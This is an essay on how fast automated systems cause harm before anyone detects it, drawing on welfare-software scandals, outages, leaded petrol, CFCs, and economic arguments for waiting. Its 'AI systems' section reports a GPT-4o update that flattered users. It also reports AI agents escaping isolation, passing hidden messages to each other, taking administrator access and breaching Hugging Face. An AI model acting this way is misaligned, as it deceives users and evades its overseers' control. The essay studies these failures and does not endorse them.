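Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner using the same actions could have kept the reserve from falling below half. Four self-interested players could have done the same if they valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its value now, but at 90% they would have drained the reserve, much as the models did. The models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, though the experiment cannot show whether they undervalued the future, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate.

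Asking the models to reason for longer clearly helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%. GPT and Grok did not improve.

A single governing AI would be closer to the planner than to four rivals who cannot talk, so this failure might not apply to it. The failure would matter more if separate copies of the AI ran separate ministries and drew on the same budget, workforce or public patience.

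### Harms that the score leaves out

These tasks are easier than governing in most ways. They are short, their rules don't change, and the final score includes every cost. Failure on them is a warning, but success is much weaker evidence of how an AI would do at a task where some harms never reach the score. The beer game is harder in one respect, because each player sees only a small part of the supply chain, a limit that an AI running a whole country would not have. Developers have released more capable models since these experiments, so the failure rates may already be out of date.

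An AI governing a real country would find it hard to get the practice that Paich and Sterman's students had. They played five complete games and made nearly 200 sets of decisions, with immediate and accurate results each time. In the school case, where the total delay is thirty years, five complete rounds would take 150 years. An AI could practise on a simulated country instead, but, like a Smith predictor, it would miss any harm that its model left out.

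Suppose the swings in factory orders also exhausted the workers, and some became ill years later. The score counts only stored beer and late deliveries, so an agent could score very well while making people ill. Better handling of delay might happen to reduce the harm, because steadier orders would mean steadier work. But if the schedule with the best score were also the most exhausting, training would push the agent towards it.

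Long and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test whether agents would notice a slow cost that was left off the score, or slow down before it appeared. Researchers could test this by adding such a cost to the beer game.

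## Case records: systems that acted faster than their harms were measured

Governments and companies have run systems that caused harm faster than anyone measured it. None of the eight cases below involved a governing AI, and in most of them the victims could see the harm at once. But inquiries, company reports and historians have recorded when each harm began, who first warned of it, and when someone with authority recognised and stopped it.

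### Automated debt and fraud notices

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff checked the worst mismatches by hand, about 20,000 files a year according to Barnold Law (2023), a legal blog. The scheme known as Robodebt automated this work. Its pilot began in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency now responsible. The scheme moved online in September 2016, and shortly before Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files staff had checked in a year, as the lawyers' journal LSJ reported.

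The software often spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the software calculated that she had been overpaid. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

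Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), reports in its summary of the official inquiry that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going for almost three more years. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The policy paper *Accountability and justice* puts the total at A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed more than twenty-one years to reach that many people.

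Detecting this harm did not require a CUSUM, because people who received a false debt usually knew it was false, and many said so. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry found that officials knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. The delay was in the time between people knowing about the problem and those with the power to stop the scheme doing so.

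The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest where the warnings got lost:

- **Appeals.** People could challenge a debt at a tribunal, but a win helped only the person who had appealed. The Commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions, and the agency to pass them to senior officials.
- **Legal advice.** Lawyers' doubts could remain in draft indefinitely. The Commission asked the social services department to finalise each draft within three months or record why it had not.
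- **Staff.** Frontline workers needed a better way to report problems, and managers needed a process for answering them.
- **Outside watchdogs.** The Commission wanted departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

Investigating what had gone wrong was also slow. The inquiry received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government could return money, but Information Age's *Crude and cruel* lists emotional stress, financial hardship and death among the consequences the inquiry found.

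Michigan had a similar failure with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a year of the station's reports on innocent people whom the state had accused and fined tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the software's findings. An April 2016 audit by the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

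In May 2017 Michigan was still reviewing about 28,000 unemployment insurance fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). At that error rate, the chance that ten randomly chosen findings would all be upheld is about one in 600, so checking ten files in 2013 would probably have exposed the problem.

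Neither agency randomly checked its own output. They relied on complaints, which arrived one at a time, usually from people the software had just labelled as debtors or cheats. Complaints also reveal errors in only one direction, because people rarely complain that their fine is too small. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later audit that found the Michigan agency set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and may have missed US$840 million.

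### Software updates that went everywhere at once

Some harms are so obvious that automatic monitors detect them within minutes. CrowdStrike, an American company whose software watches computers for attacks, released a small update to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and many of them crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the update at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes disruption at hospitals and airlines and gives Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected computers. That is an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute over the 78 minutes before the withdrawal.

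Withdrawing the update protected only computers that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike needed until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows sensors back online, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Recovery took about 200 times as long as the update had been live.

CrowdStrike had tested the update with an automatic checker, but the checker had a bug. The company trusted the checker partly because four earlier updates of the same kind had worked. It released new program code in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the smaller content updates, which had to keep pace with attackers, to everyone immediately. After the crash, CrowdStrike promised to release those in stages too.

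At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, the alarm was even faster but barely shortened the outage. On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed who could read certain database tables. This made a query return duplicate entries, and a list that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors grew past the 200 items its servers could handle. The servers crashed when they loaded it. Cloudflare generated a new list every five minutes and sent it across its whole network, because the automated visitors it tries to block change their methods quickly.

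The timeline that Cloudflare (2025) published makes it possible to split up the delay.

| Stage | Time (UTC) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First errors to first automated detection | 11:28–11:31 | 3 |
| Detection to confidence about the cause | 11:31–13:37 | 126 |
| Confidence about the cause to main repair | 13:37–14:30 | 53 |

Finding the cause took more than two-thirds of the three hours, although detection took less than 2%. The engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new list could be good or bad. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time, which seemed to confirm the wrong theory. Some services did not recover until 17:06.

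Cloudflare could at least restore an old copy of the list, but a government that found the harmful reform among thousands could rarely return the country to its earlier state.

### AI systems

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

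The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery, and the company trusted the favourable numbers.

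OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI began a full return to the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and the first warning came before the launch. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over qualitative concerns even when the measurements look good.

This correction was fast, but it fixed only what people could notice. A version that flattered a tenth as much might have drawn no complaints, and it could have changed how people handle disagreements for years. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how the five days affected anyone's decisions or relationships, so it is unknown how much damage remained after the rollback.

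The second AI case shows that an organisation can observe a problem for weeks without understanding it. During 2026 OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on computers that were supposed to isolate them, but the agents found ways out. They left messages for each other on a server that supplied software packages and used the same server to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

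| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on the server | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | In late May one team noticed the messages and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Opened a security incident, removed credentials and began repairs |
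| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Finished rebuilding the server |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received another alert, began stopping the evaluation runs and connected the agents to the break-in |

OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing until 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Hugging Face had disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company about it without realising that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

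Information about the message board and what it meant existed, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not have it. They fixed the server, and rebuilding it happened to erase the messages. But the agents still had impossible tasks and strong habits of persistence, and they had been rewarded for getting around obstacles, so the behaviour returned as soon as the tests resumed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the similar findings of a panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which concluded that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only in July.

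The agents acted much faster than the company learned what they were doing. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions in the campaign. OpenAI could change the passwords and stop the tests, but it could not undo the copying of private data. These agents were pursuing their assigned tasks by forbidden means, which makes them a poor model of a well-meaning governing AI. The human delay is the closer parallel, because a cabinet with a veto would also have to decide which scattered reports of odd behaviour mattered.

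### What governments let AI do in 2026

Governments still give AI far less authority than a governing AI would have. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, writes that agencies increasingly use AI to speed up routine work, and warns about its use in decisions on rights, benefits or safety. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece by the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, proposes three levels of authority for AI in US agencies. At the lowest level AI would only advise, and at the middle level it could take reversible actions within narrow limits. At the highest it could alter important records or make decisions with legal and financial consequences, but only after independent evaluation.

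These are proposals, and they don't show how many agencies have already granted each level of authority. Robodebt and MiDAS would both belong at the highest level. Governments gave that authority to ordinary software a decade earlier without any such evaluation, so the present limits on AI's authority may reflect caution about AI more than about automation.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

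The closest historical parallels to the school case come from chemistry. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the United States in 1923 because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. A government scientist had warned the US Public Health Service about it the year before. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

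A government committee examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers in Ohio, found no good grounds for a ban, and cautioned that longer experience might show otherwise. Its study lasted only months, too short to reveal a slow harm, and the long-term research that followed depended heavily on industry money. The United States began to cut the lead in petrol in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 74 years after the first warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

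After the cuts began, the average blood lead level of Americans fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. But lead remains in soil for a very long time, and its effects on children's brains last for life. In 2022, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. This is about 0.17 standard deviations, too small for any family to have detected in a single child.

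The other parallel is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s onwards. In 1974, before anyone had measured the damage, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland used a model to predict that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

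Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, in 1987. Rich countries ended most production by 1996 and the rest of the world by 2010. Because the gases can last for decades or even a century in the air, ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, according to a United Nations assessment published in 2023. That would be about 70 years after rich countries stopped most production and 92 years after the first warning.

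The ozone case went better than the lead case partly because chemists knew the mechanism in advance and knew which measurement to watch. It also helped that a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting gas and could develop substitutes. A correct forecast can shorten the delay by decades if governments act on it.

### Harms missing from the record

Somebody found the harm in all eight cases, so they cannot show how often harms go undetected. This selection bias is especially strong for recent systems. MiDAS dates from 2013, so a harm from it that took twenty years to appear would not be visible until 2033.

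Suppose half of the harms from automated government take three years to detect and the other half take thirty. Anyone who surveyed such systems today would find only the quick half and conclude that detection takes three years on average, when the true figure is 16.5. The short delays among the recent cases are therefore weak evidence that modern monitoring is good, because the slower harms may not have been detected yet.

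Lead and CFCs were also unusually easy to trace because they left chemical evidence, unlike a social harm such as a generation becoming worse at settling quarrels. Lead stays in blood, bone and soil, and instruments can measure chlorine in the upper atmosphere.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because inquiries investigate disasters and rarely write up the updates and reforms that worked. CrowdStrike's report mentions the four earlier updates only because the fifth failed. These cases show that fast systems can cause harm before the people monitoring them detect it, but not how often this happens.

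### How common are false alarms?

If every warning led to a halt, governments would also stop harmless reforms. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that someone had called false alarms and judged that only four were: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others turned out to be real risks, unsettled questions, warnings that never led to regulation, or choices between one risk and another.

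Acting on a false alarm can cause harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a form of paralysis. Still, four false alarms is a small number, and if that count is right, governments could reasonably act on weaker evidence than they usually demand.

The count depends heavily on how the cases were classified. An unsettled case may still turn out to be a false alarm, and a product that a company abandons after a warning seldom gets the further research that could show it was safe. Tickner had also long advocated precaution, and another reviewer might have classified the doubtful cases differently.

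The 88 cases are a collection of disputed alarms, so four out of 88 is not the false-alarm rate for all warnings. Measuring that rate would require listing every warning, including the many that nobody remembers, and following each one up.

Even an accurate rate might not apply to a governing AI. Most warnings in the review came from scientists with a specific danger in mind, whereas an AI tracking thousands of indicators would get alarms by chance alone. A warning with a plausible mechanism, like Molina and Rowland's, deserves more weight than an unexplained jump in one indicator.

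| Case | Speed | Harm began | First warning | Official recognition | Halt | What could not be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over 20,000 notices a week in late 2016 | Early 2015 | Legal doubts from the start; heavy public criticism by end of 2016 | November 2019 | November 2019 | Distress, hardship and deaths |
| MiDAS | At least 28,000 fraud findings, 2013–2015 | 2013 | Press reports by about spring 2015 | Autumn 2015 (agency); April 2016 (auditor) | Staff checks promised in autumn 2015 | Years spent under false accusations |
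| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | None before release | Within 78 minutes | 05:27 UTC | Disrupted hospital and airline services |
| Cloudflare | New file to the whole network every five minutes | 18 November 2025, 11:28 UTC | 11:31 UTC | 13:37 UTC | 14:30 UTC; full recovery 17:06 | Hours of lost service |
| GPT-4o update | Two-day rollout to a product with 500 million weekly users | 24 April 2025 | Testers, before launch | 27 April | 28–29 April | Effects on users, size unknown |
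| OpenAI agents | About 17,600 actions in several days | 12 May 2026 | Late May | 19–20 July | From 19 July | Copying of private data |
| Leaded petrol (US) | Most petrol by the mid-1930s | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 | 1996 | Lost IQ; lead in soil |
| CFCs | Worldwide use within a few decades | Use from the 1930s; large ozone losses by the early 1980s | 1974 | 1987 | 1996 (rich countries); 2010 (elsewhere) | Extra ultraviolet exposure until about 2066 |

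## Would a far more capable AI remove the delay?

A more capable observer might have caught many of the warnings people missed in these cases. Robodebt ran for almost three years after heavy public criticism, and Cloudflare's engineers lost time pursuing a wrong theory. If a far more capable AI did better at every stage of the loop, the danger of governing quickly might shrink or disappear.

### The optimistic case

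In the school case, the harm begins when young children stop practising how to settle arguments. A capable AI with access to every classroom might notice within a year that they were getting worse at it, without waiting for a survey of 26-year-olds. If it found the cause and chose a correction at once, and the schools still took four years to rebuild, the total delay would be five years instead of thirty. About 2.5 million children would start school under the flawed system, instead of 15 million.

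A far more capable AI might also foresee the harm before any child was affected. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) disputes this view but reports its best-known version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could work out a great deal from very little evidence. Molina and Rowland foresaw the damage to the ozone layer, and a superintelligence might likewise foresee the harms of every reform it considered.

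The AI could run experiments to learn what it could not predict. One town's schools might use tutoring only for mathematics and another's only in the mornings. With thousands of towns, it could separate effects that a single national reform would mix together. If a trial went badly, the AI could retrain thousands of teachers at the same time.

The AI could also slow down when it had to. Engineering textbooks explain how delay causes overshoot, and an AI able to run a country would know this. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 reforms a year had slow effects. It could phase in those 100 over many years and make the other 9,900 at full speed. If it chose the right speed for each reform, nobody would need to impose a speed limit on it.

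So far, AI models have shown little of this restraint. For example, they drained the shared electricity reserve. But those models were far less capable than the AI in this argument.

### Delays that lie in the world

Children take about twenty years to grow up, and some cancers appear decades after exposure to their cause. Luuk, who works in drug research at Pfizer, describes similar delays for medicines, where chemists need days or weeks to make a new compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects takes decades. His paper is about whether a superintelligence could quickly gain power over humanity, so it applies to government by analogy.

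Luuk simulated an agent that searches through possible discoveries, some of which depend on earlier ones. It tests one idea at a time. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance that it picks a useful one is

β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in ten would work. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 picks a useful idea 19% of the time. A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so it progresses about 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

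In this model, a more intelligent agent saves only the time spent on useless tests. Even a perfect agent needed about nine tests, so it finished in 9.4 time units when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100. If each test lasted a twenty-year childhood, nine in a row would take 180 years.

Fixed waits also matter more to a more capable agent, because it wastes less time elsewhere. In the version with fast tests, the superintelligent agent's lead over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when Luuk added compulsory approval delays to 10 of the 100 possible discoveries.

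The simulation assumes that a test takes the same time however clever the experimenter is. Optimists would dispute this, since a cleverer experimenter might find a shorter test, such as a test for a chemical in the blood that appears years before a disease does. The simulated agent also can't run tests in parallel, though a government could. Nine unrelated twenty-year trials would take twenty years if they all started together. But Luuk points out that parallel trials can only help so much, because discoveries build on each other. If researchers have to learn what went wrong for one generation before they can design better schools for the next, the second trial starts twenty years after the first.

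Luuk replies to Bostrom that reasoning produces knowledge only once a test confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Without a test, nobody could be sure which of the period's predictions to trust, though optimists could point out that anyone who trusted this one from the start would have been right 48 years early.

Even an AI with exactly the right values can't observe now how this year's tutoring will affect people at forty. But it would have good reason to take the wait into account and slow down, so the optimists' last argument still holds for such an AI.

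### People who adapt to the AI

A forecast can fail because people respond to the government that makes it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI developers train systems as if the world would not react to them. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour, and patterns in the training data stop holding. The harder a system exploits those patterns, the sooner they break, and a more capable system can cause sharper breaks because it gives people stronger reasons to adapt.

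One of their examples is students who reorganise how they learn around AI tutors. These students might find ways to get answers out of the tutor. Their test scores would then rise without a matching rise in understanding, and the AI's forecasts would rely on a link between scores and understanding that its own reform had broken.

A small calculation shows when a capable AI could allow for people's reactions to its forecasts. Suppose it publishes a forecast, f, of how many people will visit a clinic tomorrow. Some people stay away when they expect a crowd, so the actual number is 90 − c × f, where c measures how strongly they react.

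If c is 0.5, a forecast of 60 comes true. An AI could find this forecast by using each day's visitor count as the next day's forecast. A forecast of 90 brings 45 visitors, a forecast of 45 brings about 68, and the error halves each time. If c is 1.5, the forecast that comes true is 36, but the AI can't find it this way. A forecast of 40 brings 30 visitors, a forecast of 30 brings 45, and each error is 1.5 times the one before.

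An AI that knew c could calculate the right forecast immediately. But c describes how people respond to a kind of government that has never existed, so the AI would have to learn c by watching them. That takes a few days at a clinic and could take decades in schools. Trivedi and colleagues add that AI systems can change policy in days, while people and institutions need weeks, months or years to adjust. An AI that judged a reform after a month would be measuring people who had not yet adapted to it.

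Adaptation can also reduce harm. Parents who noticed that their children rarely played together might start clubs, and the children who joined would be harmed less. If mainly well-off parents did this, the national average would improve, which would make the harm to other children harder to see.

Correct values don't remove this problem either. Trivedi and colleagues write that a system can match its specification, "values included", and still make things worse. Theirs is a position paper, and its examples come from much narrower systems, such as pricing algorithms that learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices. They also concede that the general kinds of reactions people will have are predictable, though the details are uncertain. A capable AI with good values could therefore expect surprises and leave itself time to respond to them.

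### Losses that the AI does not count

The case that greater capability would remove the delay is weakest for an AI whose values leave something out. An AI's forecasts can miss a harm it cares about, just as a Smith predictor's model can miss part of the process it controls. The AI then has a reason to look for the gap, and greater skill helps it look. An AI whose values omit the harm has no such reason, and might see that adults were getting worse at settling quarrels but treat this as a neutral fact.

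Greater skill could lengthen the delay. An AI that cares about court backlogs but not about people's ability to settle disputes themselves could give every household a patient AI mediator. The backlogs would disappear, and with them the main sign that people were losing that ability.

Most losses affect something the AI measures, though the effect may be small. For example, people who quarrel at work also change jobs, which costs money. If a drop of 1 standard deviation in an unmeasured ability changes a measured outcome by only 0.2 standard deviations, each observation of that outcome carries 4% as much information about the drop as a direct measurement of the ability would. Detecting the drop could then take up to 25 times as long.

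An AI that knew its values might be incomplete could ask people what it was missing and slow down wherever they were worried. This would help with losses that people can already name. But in the school case, parents might not notice the loss until the first pupils grew up, so the AI would have to wait just as long to learn of it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes a general version of this argument. He writes that people's statements of what they value leave out things they will later recognise as important. An AI given the values of 2026 would still be pursuing them in 2050, when the AI might be too hard to change. One of his charts shows a 68% gap in welfare by then, but his printed equations describe only human decision-making capacity and delegation to AI, so they don't show where the 68% comes from.

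This problem affects only an AI with an error in its values. But until the harm its values omit appears, people might not be able to tell it from an AI with no error. Both would forecast well, correct the harms they counted, and act more slowly when those harms would take a long time to appear. If voters can't tell which AI they have, they can't rely on it to restrain itself.

### Accounts of slow catastrophe

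Several writers argue that gradual losses from AI could end in catastrophe. They mostly discuss many AI systems spread across society, so their arguments apply only partly to a single governing AI.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligence with an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

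Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have destroyed public trust, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way into essential systems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the worldwide effects of COVID-19 showed. This interconnection makes a global collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that humanity couldn't recover. She leaves simulations and the search for early-warning signals to later research.

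*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without any sudden shock. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through votes and purchases, and partly because all three depend on human work. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't neglect them entirely. If AI did this work, institutions could drift away from what people want while still running smoothly. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every AI followed its instructions.

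A state could respond by taxing AI companies and giving the money to people who had lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. If an AI governed such a state, the AI's slow harms would build up while the voters and courts that could overrule it lost their power.

They support the first half of the argument with evidence. Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century. Oil-rich states, which need less tax from their citizens, tend to be less answerable to them. The prediction that AI would have the same effect on a larger scale is an argument by analogy. They also say that influence is hard to measure because there is often no outside standard for it, and they propose indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

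Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them hardly resist as they lose influence. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, because their laws and institutions already differ. He suggests that fear of advanced AI might even cause a *social singularity*, an upheaval that redirects or stops its development before it arrives.

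Jedlička relies on historical comparisons, mainly to spot patterns, and notes that the direct impact of revolts like the Luddites' was often short-lived. His objection is strongest for harms that people feel at once. The Luddites knew what threatened their work, but people wouldn't revolt against tutoring software over a weakness that might show in their children twenty years later. He accepts that some harms become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change, and that humanity's past success at correcting itself may partly reflect luck.

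His point about differences between countries is more useful here. A country that kept its old schools would give everyone else a comparison group. If one AI governed the whole world, there might be no such group. In a footnote, he allows that a superintelligence with enough data might foresee social upheavals, though it might also trigger them or steer people towards them.

Sahoo explains why institutions might neglect a slow harm even after someone detects it. He calls the habit of putting visible crises ahead of hidden long-term problems *policy myopia*. In his account, AI systems that reward attention strengthen this habit, governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's decisions.

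In Sahoo's model, human capacity shrinks each year by 8% times the share of decisions people have handed to AI, and by another 9% if the remaining capacity goes unused. With full delegation and no use, capacity halves about every 3.7 years. The printed equation has no term that would let capacity grow, so the loss is irreversible by assumption. Yet one of his charts shows capacity recovering after a thorough reform of institutions, and the equation can't produce that recovery.

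Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. He says its share of total federal spending fell from 86% to 52%, but those figures imply a total of about $175 billion, and the actual budget is trillions of dollars. Even if the fall in dollars is right, it doesn't show that officials lost the ability to plan ahead.

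A governing AI might avoid this problem. It would prioritize issues that make headlines only if its designers had rewarded it for attention, as Sahoo assumes. The institutions supervising it could still suffer from policy myopia.

| Account | Speed | Visibility | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Slow build-up, then sudden collapse; no timescale given | People see separate disruptions but can miss how they add up | A shock hits a society too weak to recover |
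| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual, with no sudden jump in AI ability needed | Economic growth and good services may hide the loss | People can no longer influence institutions; no date given |
| Jedlička | Differs between countries; may be gradual for years, then abrupt | People notice and resist many harms, but see some only after entrenchment | Outcomes stay open, though control of AI could be lost for good |
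| Sahoo | 15 to 20 years in the main case, 8 to 50 across other settings | Each step looks reasonable, and the loss becomes visible too late | Human capacity falls below a threshold |

### Which waits can intelligence shorten?

The accounts disagree about whether people would notice a slow harm in time, and the optimists expect the AI to notice it for them. Whether a far more capable AI would remove the delay depends on what causes the delay.

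| Cause of the wait | Example | Could a more capable AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faint signals or many possible causes | A small rise in job-leaving after thousands of reforms | Yes, with better measurements and trials in different regions |
| A slow process with a known early sign | Lead poisoning, which blood tests can reveal before lasting damage is obvious | Yes, often by years |
| A slow process with no confirmed early sign | Tutoring and adult cooperation | Perhaps, but confirming a sign may require waiting for one generation |
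| People's reactions to a new kind of government | Children learning to coax answers from a tutor | Partly; the AI can expect reactions but has to observe how strong they are |
| A loss missing from the AI's values | People's ability to settle their own disputes | No, unless it affects something the AI counts or people point it out |

The third row is the hardest to judge. If researchers confirm that playground quarrels at age eight predict workplace quarrels at age thirty, they have to wait the twenty years only once, unless a later reform breaks the link.

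Researchers could use old reforms to partly test how far intelligence shortens the delay in detecting harm. They could give an AI only the records that existed two years after each reform and ask it to forecast the effects at twenty years. The AI must not have learned the outcomes during training, so the researchers would need obscure reforms or a model trained only on older texts. Even accurate forecasts would show only that the AI can foresee the kinds of harm that somebody eventually recorded.

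## Economics: when slowing down is worth its cost

A government that can't shorten the wait for evidence has to decide whether to act before the evidence arrives. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first in decisions about land and more recently in decisions about AI.

### The value of an open choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could develop now or later. Building now would permanently destroy wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. The government would lose the chance to use what it learns later. The OECD, which credits Claude Henry with the same idea in the same year, defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. This value exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity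 to learn.

Suppose an irreversible reform is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting now is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If the government waits a year and then learns whether the reform is good, it goes ahead only if it is, which is worth 8 on average. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, meaning that a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today, waiting is worth 7.2. Waiting is therefore better even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

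*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of this advantage. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the government waits. Here it is 5.4, the gain over waiting a year and then acting without having learned anything, which would be worth 1.8. The option value used in investment theory is the net gain from waiting instead of acting now, here 5.2.

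If the truth takes n years to appear, waiting is worth 8 × 0.9ⁿ. If it takes more than about 13 years, acting now is better, because waiting is worth less than 2.

| Years until the truth appears | Waiting, discount factor 0.9 | Waiting, discount factor 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 22 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 46 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

A long detection delay is therefore a reason for caution, but also a reason not to wait. In the school case, where detection takes 22 years, whether to wait depends on how much the government values the future. It should act now if its discount factor is 0.9 and wait if it is 0.97.

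The table also assumes that people will learn whether the reform is harmful even if nobody uses it. But keeping the old schools won't reveal what tutoring does to adults. If harm appears only through use, a government that merely waits learns nothing about it and loses a tenth of the reform's value each year.

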